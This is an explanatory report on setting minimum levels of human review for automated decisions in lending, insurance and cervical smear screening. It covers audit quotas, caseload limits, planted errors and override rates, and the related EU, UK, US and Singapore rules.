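A firm can protect the depth of each review by setting a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. If Cigna's doctors had to spend five minutes on each claim, a batch of 50 would take them more than four hours. The firm can find the right figure by planting known errors in the cases, having reviewers work at several speeds, and noting when they start to miss more of the errors. But a reviewer can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it, and managers may come to treat the maximum caseload as the normal one.

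Other minimums reserve for people whole classes of decision, such as refusals, large sums and acts that are hard to undo. For example, Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, reports that European Union law lets online platforms remove posts automatically but requires "appropriately qualified staff" to take part when a user complains.

The loss rule can set the threshold for what counts as a large sum. Suppose software gets 3% of a lender's loan decisions wrong, review lowers that to 2%, and each review costs £20. Reviewing 100 loans then costs £2,000 and prevents one error, so review saves money when an error costs more than £2,000. If the lender loses 40% of a bad loan, the threshold is £5,000. Staff can avoid review by splitting a £6,000 loan into two of £3,000, or by recording a refusal as an application that the customer withdrew.

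A firm can also set a minimum number of trained reviewers to employ, which protects its capacity for review rather than any particular decision. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an American laboratory to have "a sufficient number" of qualified smear screeners, but the laboratory must decide what is sufficient. A lender could estimate its minimum by dividing the number of applications that people would have to take over if its model failed by the number that one underwriter can handle. But it could meet that minimum on paper with employees who passed a course and have not decided an application for three years.

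Finally, a firm can limit automated decisions to the number its reviewers can support with audits, so that automated volume must fall when reviewers are short. If it has to audit 2% of automated decisions and can complete only 12 audits this week, it may automate only 600 decisions. A team under pressure can get around this limit by rushing the audits, so this form also needs a minimum time per audit.

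### The rules on cervical smears

American laboratories that read cervical smears have worked under several of these forms at once for more than thirty years. A smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells from the cervix. A screener searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells, which most slides don't contain. If she misses some, the patient may develop cancer years later. Her decision isn't automated, although since 2003 some laboratories have used imaging devices that pick out the parts of a slide for her to look at. But the laboratory has the same reason to hurry her as a bank has to hurry an underwriter.

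In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed cut-rate "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Before 1988, according to Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, abuses included paying screeners by the case and setting quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards in 1988. The current regulation, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules, has four main requirements for these slides:

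- An experienced screener or supervisor must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners judged negative. The laboratory must choose them at random, include some from women at higher risk, and finish the check before it reports those patients' results.
- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or fit those 100 into less than eight hours of work.
- The technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on her accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.
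- The technical supervisor must confirm every slide that a screener judged abnormal.

The regulation describes the 100 slides as an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Over an eight-hour day, the limit also sets a minimum average time of 4.8 minutes a slide, so a screener who works four hours may examine only 50. Ten screeners can examine at most 1,000 slides a day, so a laboratory that loses screeners has to accept less work.

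### Whether re-examining a tenth worked

A random tenth of the cases will contain only about a tenth of the errors, and reviewers miss some of those. Amaral, Santos and colleagues (2003), in *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade*, tested this kind of review at a large Brazilian laboratory. Pathologists examined 2,750 smears that screeners had judged negative and found 84 abnormal ones. The random tenth contained 12 of these, and the reviewer who checked it found six.

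Another experienced screener spent one minute on each of the 2,750 smears, about 46 hours in total, and found 62 of the 84, including all six with the most serious abnormalities. A full check of the random tenth would take 21 hours at the fastest pace the American rule allows. The quick check therefore found between four and five times as many errors per hour, although it also raised 36 false alarms that somebody had to resolve. In another Brazilian comparison, Tavares found seven additional abnormal smears by re-examining a random tenth, 32 by re-examining the smears of women at higher risk, and 132 by quickly checking every smear.

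By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England were also giving every negative slide a quick second look, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. A quick check may suit lending less well, because the sign of a wrong decision is often in a document that the reviewer has to open and read.

The random tenth is more useful as a measurement. In the study by Amaral and colleagues, it gave an error rate of 2.3% among the negative smears, when the true rate was 3.1%. But *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which people re-examining negative slides caught only 30% of the abnormal ones, and none of those with more serious changes. Suppose a laboratory's screeners receive 1,000 abnormal smears and miss 200. If reviewers re-examine all the negatives and find 30% of the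 missed smears, the laboratory will count 60 errors and conclude that its screeners caught 800 out of 860, or 93%, when they actually caught 80%. Most American laboratories reported figures well above 95%, according to Renshaw and colleagues, while large blinded studies found a true figure of around 80%.

Reviewers who know that a colleague has already cleared every slide have little reason to expect an abnormal one. Some laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom therefore do the quick look before the full examination. The reviewer then sees normal and abnormal slides mixed together, and the laboratory can calculate how many of the abnormal ones she catches. At least two Welsh laboratories planted slides they knew to be abnormal.

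Targeted checks found errors at a far higher rate than random ones. *CDC's Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a table of older studies, lists a state laboratory that found errors in 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears and in 13.6% of earlier smears from women who later had a serious abnormality. The federal regulation also requires a five-year look back of this kind, but it comes too late to prevent the abnormality that prompted it.

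*Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* is more favourable to the method and concludes that it is worthwhile. Among 3,097 slides, reviewers found seven errors in the original reports. Seven errors in a tenth of the slides suggest about 70 in all of them. Correcting only seven does little for patients unless the laboratory also finds out why the errors happened and prevents new ones.

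A laboratory can also fill the quota with slides it had to re-examine anyway. Rules published by the Illinois General Assembly limit this by letting a laboratory count no more than half of the slides it rescreens under another requirement. They also apply the 10% quota to each screener separately, so a laboratory can't concentrate its checks on its best screeners.

### Whether the slide limit worked

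Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that workload limits were one of the main reasons quality had risen since 1988. That is plausible, since the limits ended quotas. But laboratories also changed their slides, equipment and staff testing over the same years, and nobody ran a comparison to separate the effects. Moriarty also said the original numbers had no scientific backing.

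Laboratories have tended to treat the maximum as the standard. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the same body, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit of 100, although the regulation requires supervisors to set each screener's limit according to performance. He had never found a laboratory that had caught one of its own screeners going too fast. When he worked out the hourly rates, the breaches surprised everyone.

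Imaging devices weakened the limit further. A slide counts as half if the screener clears it after looking only at the areas the device picked out, and as one and a half if she sees something suspicious and examines the whole slide. She can therefore clear up to 200 slides a day. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who reviewed the evidence, concluded that accuracy falls when screeners examine more than about 100 actual slides a day. In two small trials, each with three screeners, those who sped up beyond that number spent less time on each area, examined fewer slides in full and missed more abnormalities.

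The counting method probably makes this worse, because a full examination uses three times as much of the daily allowance as a quick clearance. A screener who examines 20% of her slides in full can screen 143 a day. If she examines only 3% in full, the lowest share Elsheikh mentions, she can screen 189. Some laboratories also encouraged screeners to meet "productivity expectations". Regulators don't usually treat these as illegal targets, because managers set them for each individual.

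In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these devices average no more than 70 slides a day, by the official counting method. It also recommended full examination of at least 15% of slides, or of twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. The minimum share therefore rises above 15% when a laboratory's rate of abnormal results is high enough.

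New York has a stricter limit but proposes to relax it. The state allows 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 if the laboratory's director approves it for a particular screener. *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), an August proposal from the New York State Department of Health, would allow 100 and delete the rule on individual approval. The evidence on accuracy gives good reason to have a limit, but little reason to set it at 100 and even less to count each machine-assisted slide as half a slide.

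### A floor for the invented lender

The hypothetical lender's software decides 850 of its 1,000 weekly applications, and its underwriters do 180 reviews a week. A single minimum, such as 100 reviews a week, would be easy to state, but a hurried team could meet it by reviewing simple files. The lender would do better to set a separate minimum for each thing it could lose.

| What the lender could lose | Form of floor | Starting number |
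|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the software's error rate | Random audit | 20 automatic decisions a week |
| Protection against wrongful refusals and large losses | Decisions reserved for people | Refusals scoring 15–18% and loans over £25,000, about 50 a week |
| Depth of review | Maximum caseload | 12 reviews per underwriter in a seven-hour day |
| People able to take over from the model | Trained underwriters | Three, each deciding at least 20 real applications a week |
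| Early warning that reviewers are short | Limit on automated volume | 50 automatic decisions for each completed audit |

With ten appeals, the floor comes to about 80 reviews a week. They cost £1,600, less than half of the £3,600 the lender spends now. The rest of the 150 referrals stay outside the floor because the evidence on them conflicts. HIIG, a German research institute, studied credit lending and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, but the car lender's underwriters did worst on complex loans. The lender should settle this by measuring its own underwriters and applying the loss rule.

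Twenty audits a week give the lender 260 in a quarter. It needs 236 to show that the error rate is within a 2% limit if one audit finds a mistake. Better software hardly changes the number of audits needed each week, which depends on the limit the lender wants to prove and how old the evidence can be. With 12 audits a week, the lender would still have the 149 it needs if none finds a mistake, but a single mistake would leave it unable to show that it was within the limit.

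The limit on automated volume makes a shortage of reviewers expensive immediately. Suppose an underwriter leaves and the team completes only 12 audits. The software can then settle only 600 applications, and more than 200 others wait or go to a competitor. The lending manager will see that loss alongside the saved wages in the same week's figures, and can ask for a replacement. Under the old arrangement, the team would have skipped the audits and nobody would have noticed for a year.

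The lender should be able to relax each of the other requirements when it has evidence specific to that requirement. If a second underwriter, working blind, agrees with almost all of the software's refusals between 15% and 18% for six months, the lender can stop reserving them. A low override rate would not be enough. The maximum caseload can rise to 14 if underwriters catch as many planted errors at 14 as they did at 12. The lender can manage with fewer trained underwriters once it has shown in a rehearsal that it can detect a failing model and correct it or tighten its lending limits within a few weeks.

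The head of risk should make these decisions every six months, separately from the annual budget, and a shortage of staff should never count as a reason. The lender should restore the old numbers whenever it retrains its software or enters a new market, because the evidence for the lower ones no longer applies. If audits show that more than 2% of automatic decisions are wrong, the lender should stop using the software on the affected applications until it has fixed the fault.

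A lender with less at stake needs less than this. The European Union's data protection supervisor advises organisations to match human oversight to the level of risk and accepts lighter arrangements where the risk is low (EDPS, 2026). A firm that lends £200 for a month learns of its bad loans within weeks. It could reasonably keep the random audits, leave only refusals near the cut-off to people, and drop the other requirements.

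## What law and supervisors require of human review

Most of the floor proposed for the invented lender would be voluntary. Laws and supervisory guidance usually require a person to take part in a decision, or to take a meaningful part. Few specify how many decisions a person must check or how long each check must take, the amounts that an efficiency target puts pressure on.

### Article 22 and credit scores

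*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. The rule is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

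If the invented lender operated in the European Union, Article 22 would cover its 230 automatic refusals a week. The lender would have to either give a person a real part in each decision or rely on an exception, such as the applicant's explicit consent or proof that the automated decision is necessary for a contract. Necessity is debatable when an underwriter could decide instead. Under either exception, a refused applicant could still ask for a person to intervene, and could give their side and contest the result.

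Reviewing all 230 refusals would cost £4,600 a week at 40 minutes a file and £30 an hour, while hearing the lender's ten appeals costs £200. A lender that qualifies for an exception has to review only the decisions its applicants ask it to review.

In December 2023, in a case concerning the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that produce credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an underwriter at the bank signs off, because the bureau may already have made the decision that mattered. The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". In 2025 it added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them, which should make appeals easier to argue.

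In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million because its software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case gives little guidance to a firm whose staff look only briefly at each file.

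### The AI Act's duties on oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that detects financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own over-reliance, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

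Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for software that identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. There is no such minimum for lending, so a bank could assign one well-trained underwriter to oversee 10,000 loan decisions a week. A supervisor who objected would have to argue that the underwriter lacked the necessary "support".

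These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, European borrowers depend mainly on Article 22.

### The British test

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed firms to let software alone make significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated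 Decision-Making Guidance*.

The new law counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In draft guidance from March, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator sets out what the person involved should do:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
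- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person must meet these criteria in every case, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't count, because unchecked decisions get no human involvement.

The electrician's referral would pass this test. The lender's 850 automatic decisions would still count as automated, despite its 20 weekly audits. That is fair to the individual applicant, who gains nothing from an audit of somebody else's file. But audits are the best measure of a firm's error rate, and because they don't count towards passing the test, a firm with a fixed budget may pay for signatures on individual decisions first.

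Under the looser British rule, a lender could avoid this by admitting that its straightforward refusals are automated, hearing appeals, and spending the savings on random audits. Applicants might well be better off than if an underwriter nominally reviewed every refusal.

The details may still change. In May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO plans to follow the guidance with a statutory code.

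### What counts as "meaningful"

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to define "meaningful". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority published a final version in July 2025 that calls for manageable workloads and monitoring of override rates.

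A reviewer who has ten seconds for each file can find some obvious mistakes by the software but can rarely establish that the software is right. The Dutch authority says that less time makes a review less meaningful, though "there is no ideal time unit" because the time needed depends on the context. In one of its examples, software flags a payment as possible fraud because someone misplaced a comma in the amount. A person could spot that and clear the flag in ten seconds. Nobody could read the electrician's tax returns in that time, so a refusal after such a review would be hard to defend.

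The authority also warns that daily quotas and commercial targets may leave reviewers too little time. It suggests going through the process with reviewers to see how long a decision takes. For example, an underwriter with a target of forty files in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each. If a trial showed that reading a typical file takes fifteen minutes, the lender would have trouble calling its reviews meaningful. The trial would also give the lender a minimum review time it could defend.

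By 2019 the ICO was telling firms that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, suggests recording how often and why reviewers accept the software's output, and flagging those who routinely agree. But an agreement rate of 99.5% doesn't by itself show whether a reviewer is checking the output, since careful reviewers of good software and inattentive reviewers of poor software can have the same override rate.

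The Dutch authority therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. It also suggests deliberately introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. Ten planted errors could reveal more about a reviewer than thousands of agreements with the system, because a reviewer who catches even half of such errors has less than one chance in a thousand of missing all ten.

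Reviewers can also agree with a system because they are afraid to override it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into categories, and its advisers had formal authority to override the result. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* reports that heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so. The Dutch Data Protection Authority adds that the advisers' handbook told them the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct the categories "because the Ministry will check it". Monitoring override rates could also discourage reviewers from disagreeing if they expect to be punished for it, while those who expect to be punished for agreeing too often may reverse a few sound decisions to look independent.

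The easiest of these cases to decide is a reviewer who sees only a score, because she can't weigh the factors behind the decision, which the ICO's draft requires her to do. More time or authority wouldn't help her. The Dutch authority gives the example of a risk score of 0.5 with no indication of what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. A list of the software's reasons would help somewhat, but it would leave out facts the software doesn't have, such as the electrician's broken wrist. The authority therefore wants reviewers to be able to look beyond the software's data, and sometimes to contact the person concerned.

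It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the software does, and adding randomly chosen people to those the software has selected for investigation. The second idea resembles a random audit, but the authority proposes it to keep reviewers alert and doesn't specify how many people to add. The document is not a checklist, and organisations that responded to the draft asked the authority to clarify its legal status, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

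### American laws on medical denials

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but several states have passed laws on health insurers that refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California's took effect in January 2025 and Arizona's in July 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials*. An analysis by the California State Assembly and a summary of later laws by the American Medical Association describe the main requirements.

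| Law | Requirement for a denial |
|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another provider competent in the clinical issues, must make the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director must review it individually and use independent medical judgement |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI can't be the sole basis for it |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system can't make it, wholly or partly |

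The California and Arizona laws require a clinician to decide every denial, but they don't specify what the clinician must do before signing or how long the review must take, which is the point in dispute over Cigna's PxDx system. An insurer could argue that a quick signature satisfies Nebraska's law, because AI would then not be the "sole" basis for the denial. Arizona's wording makes that argument much harder. Cigna also denies that PxDx is an algorithm, but Arizona's law applies whether or not the insurer used AI, so a court would not have to decide whether such a system counts as one.

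Time limits on decisions may even encourage haste. *California SB 1120* (2024) gives insurers at most five business days to decide requests made before or during treatment. This limit is reasonable because patients need prompt answers. But suppose an insurer has ten doctors who each work eight hours a day and spend ten minutes on a denial, so that together they can decide 480 a day. If the software starts sending them 600 a day, the five-day limit stops the insurer from letting the files wait. It can hire doctors, approve more requests or cut the time for each denial to eight minutes, and only the last option costs it nothing that month.

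### American banking guidance after April 2026

American bank supervisors moved towards fewer fixed expectations in 2026. On 17 April the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from models that are wrong or misused. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, including the main guidance from 2011, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

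The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC says it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it (RegReport, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*), so it doesn't cover the agents that First Internet Bank and FNBO use for compliance work.

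The FDIC's reason is that controls should suit a bank's size, complexity and use of models. This could spare banks some pointless checking. Binding laws still apply, including the anti-money-laundering rules under which U.S. Bank and TD paid penalties. But a compliance officer who wants to keep reviewers can no longer tell the finance department that the supervisors' guidance on models requires them.

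### The nearest words to a minimum

Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. Under the draft guidelines, firms were to make sure that their "capabilities and capacities are adequate for their use of AI", according to TechNode Global. They would also regularly review whether their AI teams had enough capacity, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, but those teams may consist of developers rather than reviewers.

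Requiring "adequate" capacity sets a minimum only if someone has already fixed how thorough a review must be. Otherwise, a lender that is short of underwriters can make its capacity adequate by deciding that shorter reviews will do.

The guidelines' requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on capability and AI life-cycle controls start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft listed human oversight of AI systems among the life-cycle controls, so that requirement probably starts in 2028. The central bank also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

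Alain Otaegui's call for "at least some minimum level" of human involvement at European banks is closer to a minimum requirement than any of this wording, but he made it in an interview. His colleague Ruta Merkeviciute told Insurance Journal that more complex models need more human control, and that the European Banking Authority wants national supervisors to have playbooks for AI risks.

### Whether fixed amounts would go out of date

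The main objection to putting a number in a rule is that AI changes faster than rules do. American smear screeners have already had this problem with their daily slide limit. Gan Kim Yong, who chairs Singapore's central bank, said the bank had chosen principles so that firms could apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore. Banks also worry about cost. Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation warned in Insurance Journal that Europe's tighter oversight could leave its banks with higher costs, though he added that nobody in Europe wants "no rules at all".

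The objection is strong against a rule that requires review of a fixed share of cases. In the example with 100,000 decisions, reviewing 20,000 was worthwhile until better software cut errors by nine-tenths. A law requiring review of 20% of decisions would then have forced the firm to keep paying for reviews that cost more than they saved.

The objection that rules become outdated is weaker against a rule that sets what a firm must be able to prove. Supporting an error limit of 2% takes 149 random audits that find no errors, and that number stays the same as software changes. A regulator could set the limit and the maximum age of the audits, and let each firm decide how to divide the rest of its reviewers' time. The regulator would still need to revise the limit occasionally, since 2% might come to seem lax as software improves, but an outdated limit of this kind would waste little money.

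Broad terms such as "adequate" and "meaningful" never look out of date, but their meaning in practice depends on what reviewers and managers have come to regard as normal. At NatWest's lending centre, that standard fell within a year.

Small firms would find an audit rule hardest to meet. A lender that makes 50 automated decisions a month would have to audit every one of them for three months to complete 149 audits. A regulator could let such lenders pool their audits if they use the same software on similar borrowers, or exempt them and accept not knowing their error rates.

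## How a minimum is enforced, and how one was withdrawn

Few laws require a specific amount of human review, so most minimums last only as long as someone inside the organisation, or a business partner with money at stake, enforces them. The hypothetical lender's minimum of about 80 reviews costs £1,600 a week, and its lending manager could save part of that by quietly ignoring the minimum.

### Who may lower the floor

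At the invented lender, the head of risk, not the lending manager, decides when the floor may change. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on overseeing AI that writes, defends and tests software, Ghanem (2026) similarly wants a named owner outside the team that builds or runs the models. Ghanem draws on the criteria for technical, managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012, an engineering standard. Financial independence probably matters most when the threat is a budget cut, because a head of risk who relies on reviewers paid by the lending department will lose them in the next hiring freeze.

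The lender could put the £1,600 minimum in the head of risk's budget and refuse to count unspent money as a saving. If the chief executive then ordered a 10% cut in the £3,600 spent on review, the £360 would have to come from the £2,000 above the minimum. This works only if the head of risk has no efficiency target. At TD Bank, the senior officers responsible for the anti-money-laundering programme praised themselves for staying within budget.

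Anyone who wants to lower a minimum should first have to put the evidence in writing, including recent audit results and the share of errors that reviewers catch at the proposed pace. Ghanem would also record who approved each expansion of the software's freedom. This takes an hour for a manager with good evidence, but a manager whose real reason is a staff shortage has to write that down. The employee who took the minutes at U.S. Bank was careful not to record that reason.

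The lender can build its limit of 50 automatic decisions per completed audit into the software, so that automatic decisions stop when the allowance runs out and only the head of risk can restart them. It should also rehearse the stop, and Ghanem suggests timing the drills. At 170 automatic decisions a working day, a stop that takes half a day to take effect lets through 85 more decisions.

An automatic stop can make applicants wait even when nothing is wrong with the software, for example if three auditors catch flu in the same week. The head of risk could grant a written exception that expires after a week or two, as long as the team makes up the missing audits.

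### What to report beside output

The lender's monthly report should show the review rate, the median time per review and the share of errors caught, alongside the number of loans decided and the cost per loan. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review and an indicator for each. The last column of the table below applies them to the invented lender.

| Condition | Indicator | A warning sign at the lender |
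|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch without the software's help | A fall from 80% to 60% |
| Time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | A median of 20 minutes when a trial showed that reviewers need 35 |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | Approvals with no bank statements on file |
| Judgement before the machine's answer | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a view first; how often that view differed | Reviewers who never differ from the software |
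| Vigilance | Catch rate over time; override rate against the software's measured error rate | Overrides of 1% when 5% of recommendations are wrong |
| Independence | Reporting lines; a register of conflicts of interest | Auditors who report to the lending manager |
| Power to stop the software | Time to halt it in drills | No drill in the past year |

Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so nobody has shown that a firm with good scores on all seven catches more errors. Ghanem also predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample will catch more errors than having people approve every case, because people who approve everything stop paying attention. This holds only if the firm uses the audits to fix the cause of the errors, or if the people approving cases stop paying attention almost completely. A team that approves every case and catches only 20% of errors still stops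 more than a team that audits a tenth of cases and catches 90% of the errors in them, which is 9% of the total.

Reviewers can also report how much money they saved. In *Beyond the Guide* (2023), Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, advised lenders to include loan amounts and avoided costs in their quality reports, so that managers regularly see what checking contributes to profit. This gives reviewers some credit for the losses they prevent. It also tempts them to count every corrected form as a prevented loss, so someone else should estimate the savings.

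### Planted errors

To plant an error, someone outside the review team takes a realistic application, alters it so that the software's recommendation is wrong, and adds it to the queue. For example, a payslip might show an income that doesn't match the bank statements. The reviewer doesn't know which files are planted, and the person who planted them removes them before any money is paid out.

Planted files take little of reviewers' time. Four a week at 40 minutes each would cost the lender £80 a week. But the results build up slowly. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the lender needs about 80 planted errors before the change and 80 after it, or 20 weeks of results on each side. A lender planning a faster pace of work should therefore start planting errors months ahead, or use a larger batch during a trial.

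Reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than real ones. Ghanem's paper explains why with a formula from research on software reliability. If b is the chance that the software gets a given kind of file wrong and t is the chance that the reviewer then misses the error, the share of all files in which an error gets through is:

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the files that are hard for the software are also hard for people. Suppose half of a lender's files are simple and half are complicated. The software is wrong on 2% of the simple files and 18% of the complicated ones, or 10% on average. Reviewers miss 10% of errors in simple files and 50% in complicated ones. If the lender plants errors evenly across both kinds of file, it will find that reviewers miss 30% of them and expect errors to get through in 3% of files. The actual figure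 is 4.6%, because most of the software's errors are in the complicated files.

Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the software's own errors by their miss rate on planted ones. Here the ratio is 46% divided by 30%, or about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the planted errors were a fair test. To calculate the ratio, the lender needs blind second reviews of a random sample of files, and it should recalculate it with new reviews whenever it changes the software. The lender can lower the ratio by planting most of its errors in complicated files. Reviewers learn to recognise old planted files, so the lender has to keep replacing them.

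### Setting overrides against measured errors

A lender can interpret its override rate once it knows how often the software is wrong on the files that people review. Suppose blind second reviews show that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers override 1%. Even if every override were correct, the reviewers would catch at most a fifth of the errors.

If the lender also plants errors, it can work out how many overrides are mistaken. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, good corrections account for four percentage points of a 4.5% override rate. The other half point is correct recommendations that reviewers reversed, so roughly one override in nine makes a decision worse. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

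A manager who watches only the override rate can miss a change in the quality of overrides. In the lending experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement*, some evaluators could see which factors had driven the algorithm's recommendation. Tian Lu told ASU News that this did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective and effective. Lu wants banks to review separately how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

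### A test with known answers

A lender can also test its reviewers on old loans whose outcomes it knows. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, did this with 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided 50 simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit and earned ten cents for every correct decision. A decision was correct if the specialist approved a loan that the borrower repaid on time or refused one that the borrower did not. Every specialist worked under five conditions, with different applications in each.

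| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists did best when they saw only whether the AI's score was above or below a well-placed cut-off, not the score itself. Dreyfuss and Hoong explain this by showing that specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. Suppose the AI scores an application at 55, slightly favouring approval, and the specialist has doubts. She refuses if she sees the 55, but if she learns only that the score is above 50, it might be 95, so she takes it more seriously and approves. The best cut-off is roughly the score at which someone who knew nothing else would switch from refusing to approving. Showing only whether the score passed the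 cut-off also saved about three seconds per application, or 7%, compared with showing the full score.

But the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, eight points better than the best human result. The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, and on average their overrides made its decisions worse. A lender that got this result from its own staff should first ask whether they need to review these applications. It might let the software decide, audit a random sample, and give its underwriters the files where they can learn something new from the applicant.

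A simplified answer is more useful where a person must make the final decision for legal reasons. But it improves accuracy by leading people to agree with the software more often, so when the software is failing, it would probably also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. The benefit may not be general either, since the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no advantage in simplifying the AI's prediction, though its participants were online workers, not loan specialists.

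### Whether reviewers should decide first

Ghanem wants reviewers to record a judgement before they see the software's answer, on the theory that seeing it first makes them repeat its mistakes. The evidence Ghanem cites is indirect. In one study, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In another, people relied on an AI less blindly when they had to form their own view first.

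Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether specialists decided differently when they saw the AI's answer before the application rather than after it, and found no systematic difference. They also found no systematic effect from asking for an estimate before showing the second piece of information. Specialists saw the AI's answer first in only about a tenth of cases, so the test could have missed a small effect.

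Recording a judgement first is still useful as a measurement, even if it doesn't improve the decision. The lender could limit the extra time by asking for it on a random tenth of files.

### A fine for a risk officer

When a firm's controls fail, regulators can penalise the manager responsible as well as the firm. FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations that resulted from the bank's caps on money-laundering alerts.

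LaFontaine had plenty of warning. Two subordinates told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate. He also received the staff's memos about the shortage of investigators, and the OCC had repeatedly warned the bank about the caps. FinCEN had publicly penalised other banks for the same practice.

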